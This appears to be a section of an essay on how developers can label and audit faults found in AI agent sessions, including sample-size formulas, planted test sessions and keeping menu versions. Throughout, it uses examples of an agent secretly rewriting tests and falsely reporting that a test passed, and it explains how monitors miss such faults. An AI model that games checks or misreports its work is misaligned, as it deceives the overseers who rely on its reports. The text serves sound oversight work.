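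A form with three parts avoids this problem. The first part is a stable core of a few required questions, such as whether the agent changed any tests. The second is a list, revised as agents change, of faults the developer is currently watching for. The third is an open question, such as "Did anything else surprise you?", and the answers can suggest new entries for the second part. Chen and colleagues list criteria drawn from past failures as an established type of rubric, so turning comments into criteria is already familiar, but it only works for failures that somebody notices.

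### How many sessions does somebody have to read?

Let p be the share of sessions with a fault that the menu doesn't list, and q the chance that an overseer who reads such a session recognises the fault and reports it. If overseers review n randomly chosen sessions, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p × q)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 / (p × q).

| Share of sessions with the fault | Overseers who recognise it | Those who then report it | Reviews needed |
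|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 100% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 100% | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 20% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

The last row describes a menu with no "other" option and no comment box, so overseers may recognise the fault many times without the developer ever hearing of it.

If reviewing a session takes ten minutes, 3,000 reviews take 500 hours and 6,000 take 1,000 hours. A large developer can spend that much time, but it can't read every session this way. A practical arrangement would be to collect quick labels on most sessions and open comments on a random sample.

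The sample has to be random for the formula to hold. Users' complaints are not a substitute, because a user who believes the agent's report that the refund test passed has no reason to complain. An automated check can reduce the number of reviews needed. If it selects 5% of sessions and these include half of all cases of the fault, the fault appears in 1% of the selected sessions, and about 300 reviews by overseers who always recognise it are enough. But nobody can know in advance that a check will pick out an unknown fault, so overseers should still review some sessions chosen at random.

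The 50% in the table also depends on one overseer being able to recognise what another misses. If every reviewer is a copy of the same AI judge and that judge never recognises rewritten tests, all 3,000 reviews will miss them. Using human reviewers alongside several different AI judges gives some protection.

A single report may look like a mistake or an oddity, and the developer would need about 6,300 reviews for a 95% chance of at least three reports, even if overseers never missed a case. Someone also has to compare all the comments to notice that three people have described the same fault. If ten overseers review 300 sessions each, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them sees the fault, but only about a 31% chance that any of them sees it more than once.

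When overseers report no unlisted fault, the same formula gives an upper limit on how often they would report one. After 3,000 reviews without a report, the developer can be 95% confident that this rate is below 0.1% of sessions. If overseers recognise and report only one case in ten, the fault itself could still occur in almost 1% of sessions.

### Why a rarely used "other" proves little

A menu may be incomplete even if overseers choose "other" for only 0.2% of sessions. The figure would be low if overseers didn't recognise new faults, forced them into the nearest listed category, or had learned that "other" means extra typing and no response. A high figure is ambiguous too, since overseers may choose "other" to avoid a difficult decision between two listed faults.

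The developer can measure how often overseers report unlisted faults by planting sessions that contain known ones, much as Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into its testers' requests. If overseers choose "other" for ten of 50 planted sessions, they report about one in five such faults. If they then choose "other" for 0.2% of ordinary sessions, that would suggest that about 1% of those sessions contain unlisted faults. The estimate depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones, and staff who invent faults for a test will probably invent ones they would recognise themselves.

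As a second check, an auditor can reread sessions filed under the broadest listed label. This doesn't require the developer's help, as long as the sessions still exist. If overseers had no label for concealed tampering and filed all 30 cases under "wrong answer", that category would contain 530 sessions. Rereading about 50 of them at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one case, provided the second reader recognises it. The table's figure is 3,000 reviews, far more than 50, because the misfiled cases are much rarer among sessions in general than in this category.

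### Changing the menu and keeping the old records

Overseers are the first to see new faults, so any of them should be able to propose a label. The team that trains the agent knows most about how it fails, but it also benefits from a clean record, and merging "tampering" into "wrong answer" would remove tampering from the figures. A sensible rule would let the training team add labels freely but require someone outside it to approve any removal, merger or narrower definition. The developer should also keep rejected proposals, because it would be especially useful for an auditor to learn that, for example, an overseer asked for a tampering label and the team refused.

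An annual review is too infrequent for serious faults. The developer could add a provisional label after one confirmed case of concealed tampering, but wait for several cases of a minor fault. Provisional labels could become permanent or lapse on fixed dates, so that overseers don't have to relearn the list every week.

Each label needs to be stored with the version of the menu the overseer used, and each version needs its definitions, examples, start date and reasons for any change. When a definition changes substantially, a new name is safer than the old one, because using one name for two meanings can cause the "code clashes" that Koçak and Puranam studied. Developers should add corrections as new entries instead of overwriting old ones. Otherwise an auditor who finds the label "tampering" on a session from March can't tell whether an overseer noticed it in March or somebody changed the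 label in June.

Relabelling a sample of old sessions with the new list keeps fault counts comparable, as it does rubric scores, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. Suppose the March record contains 530 "wrong answers". In June, overseers reread 200 of them and find concealed tampering in 12. The best estimate for March is 32 cases, with a plausible range of about 20 to 50. If overseers find 90 cases in an equally large set of sessions from June, tampering has almost certainly increased, but if they find 40, the sample is too small to tell.

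The estimate describes what June's overseers recognise in March's sessions, which is the right basis for comparing the agents. Using it to judge March's overseers would be unfair, because they did not yet know what to look for. Their comments are better evidence of what they noticed at the time. If the developer has deleted the sessions, the auditor has only those comments and can find only tampering that somebody described.
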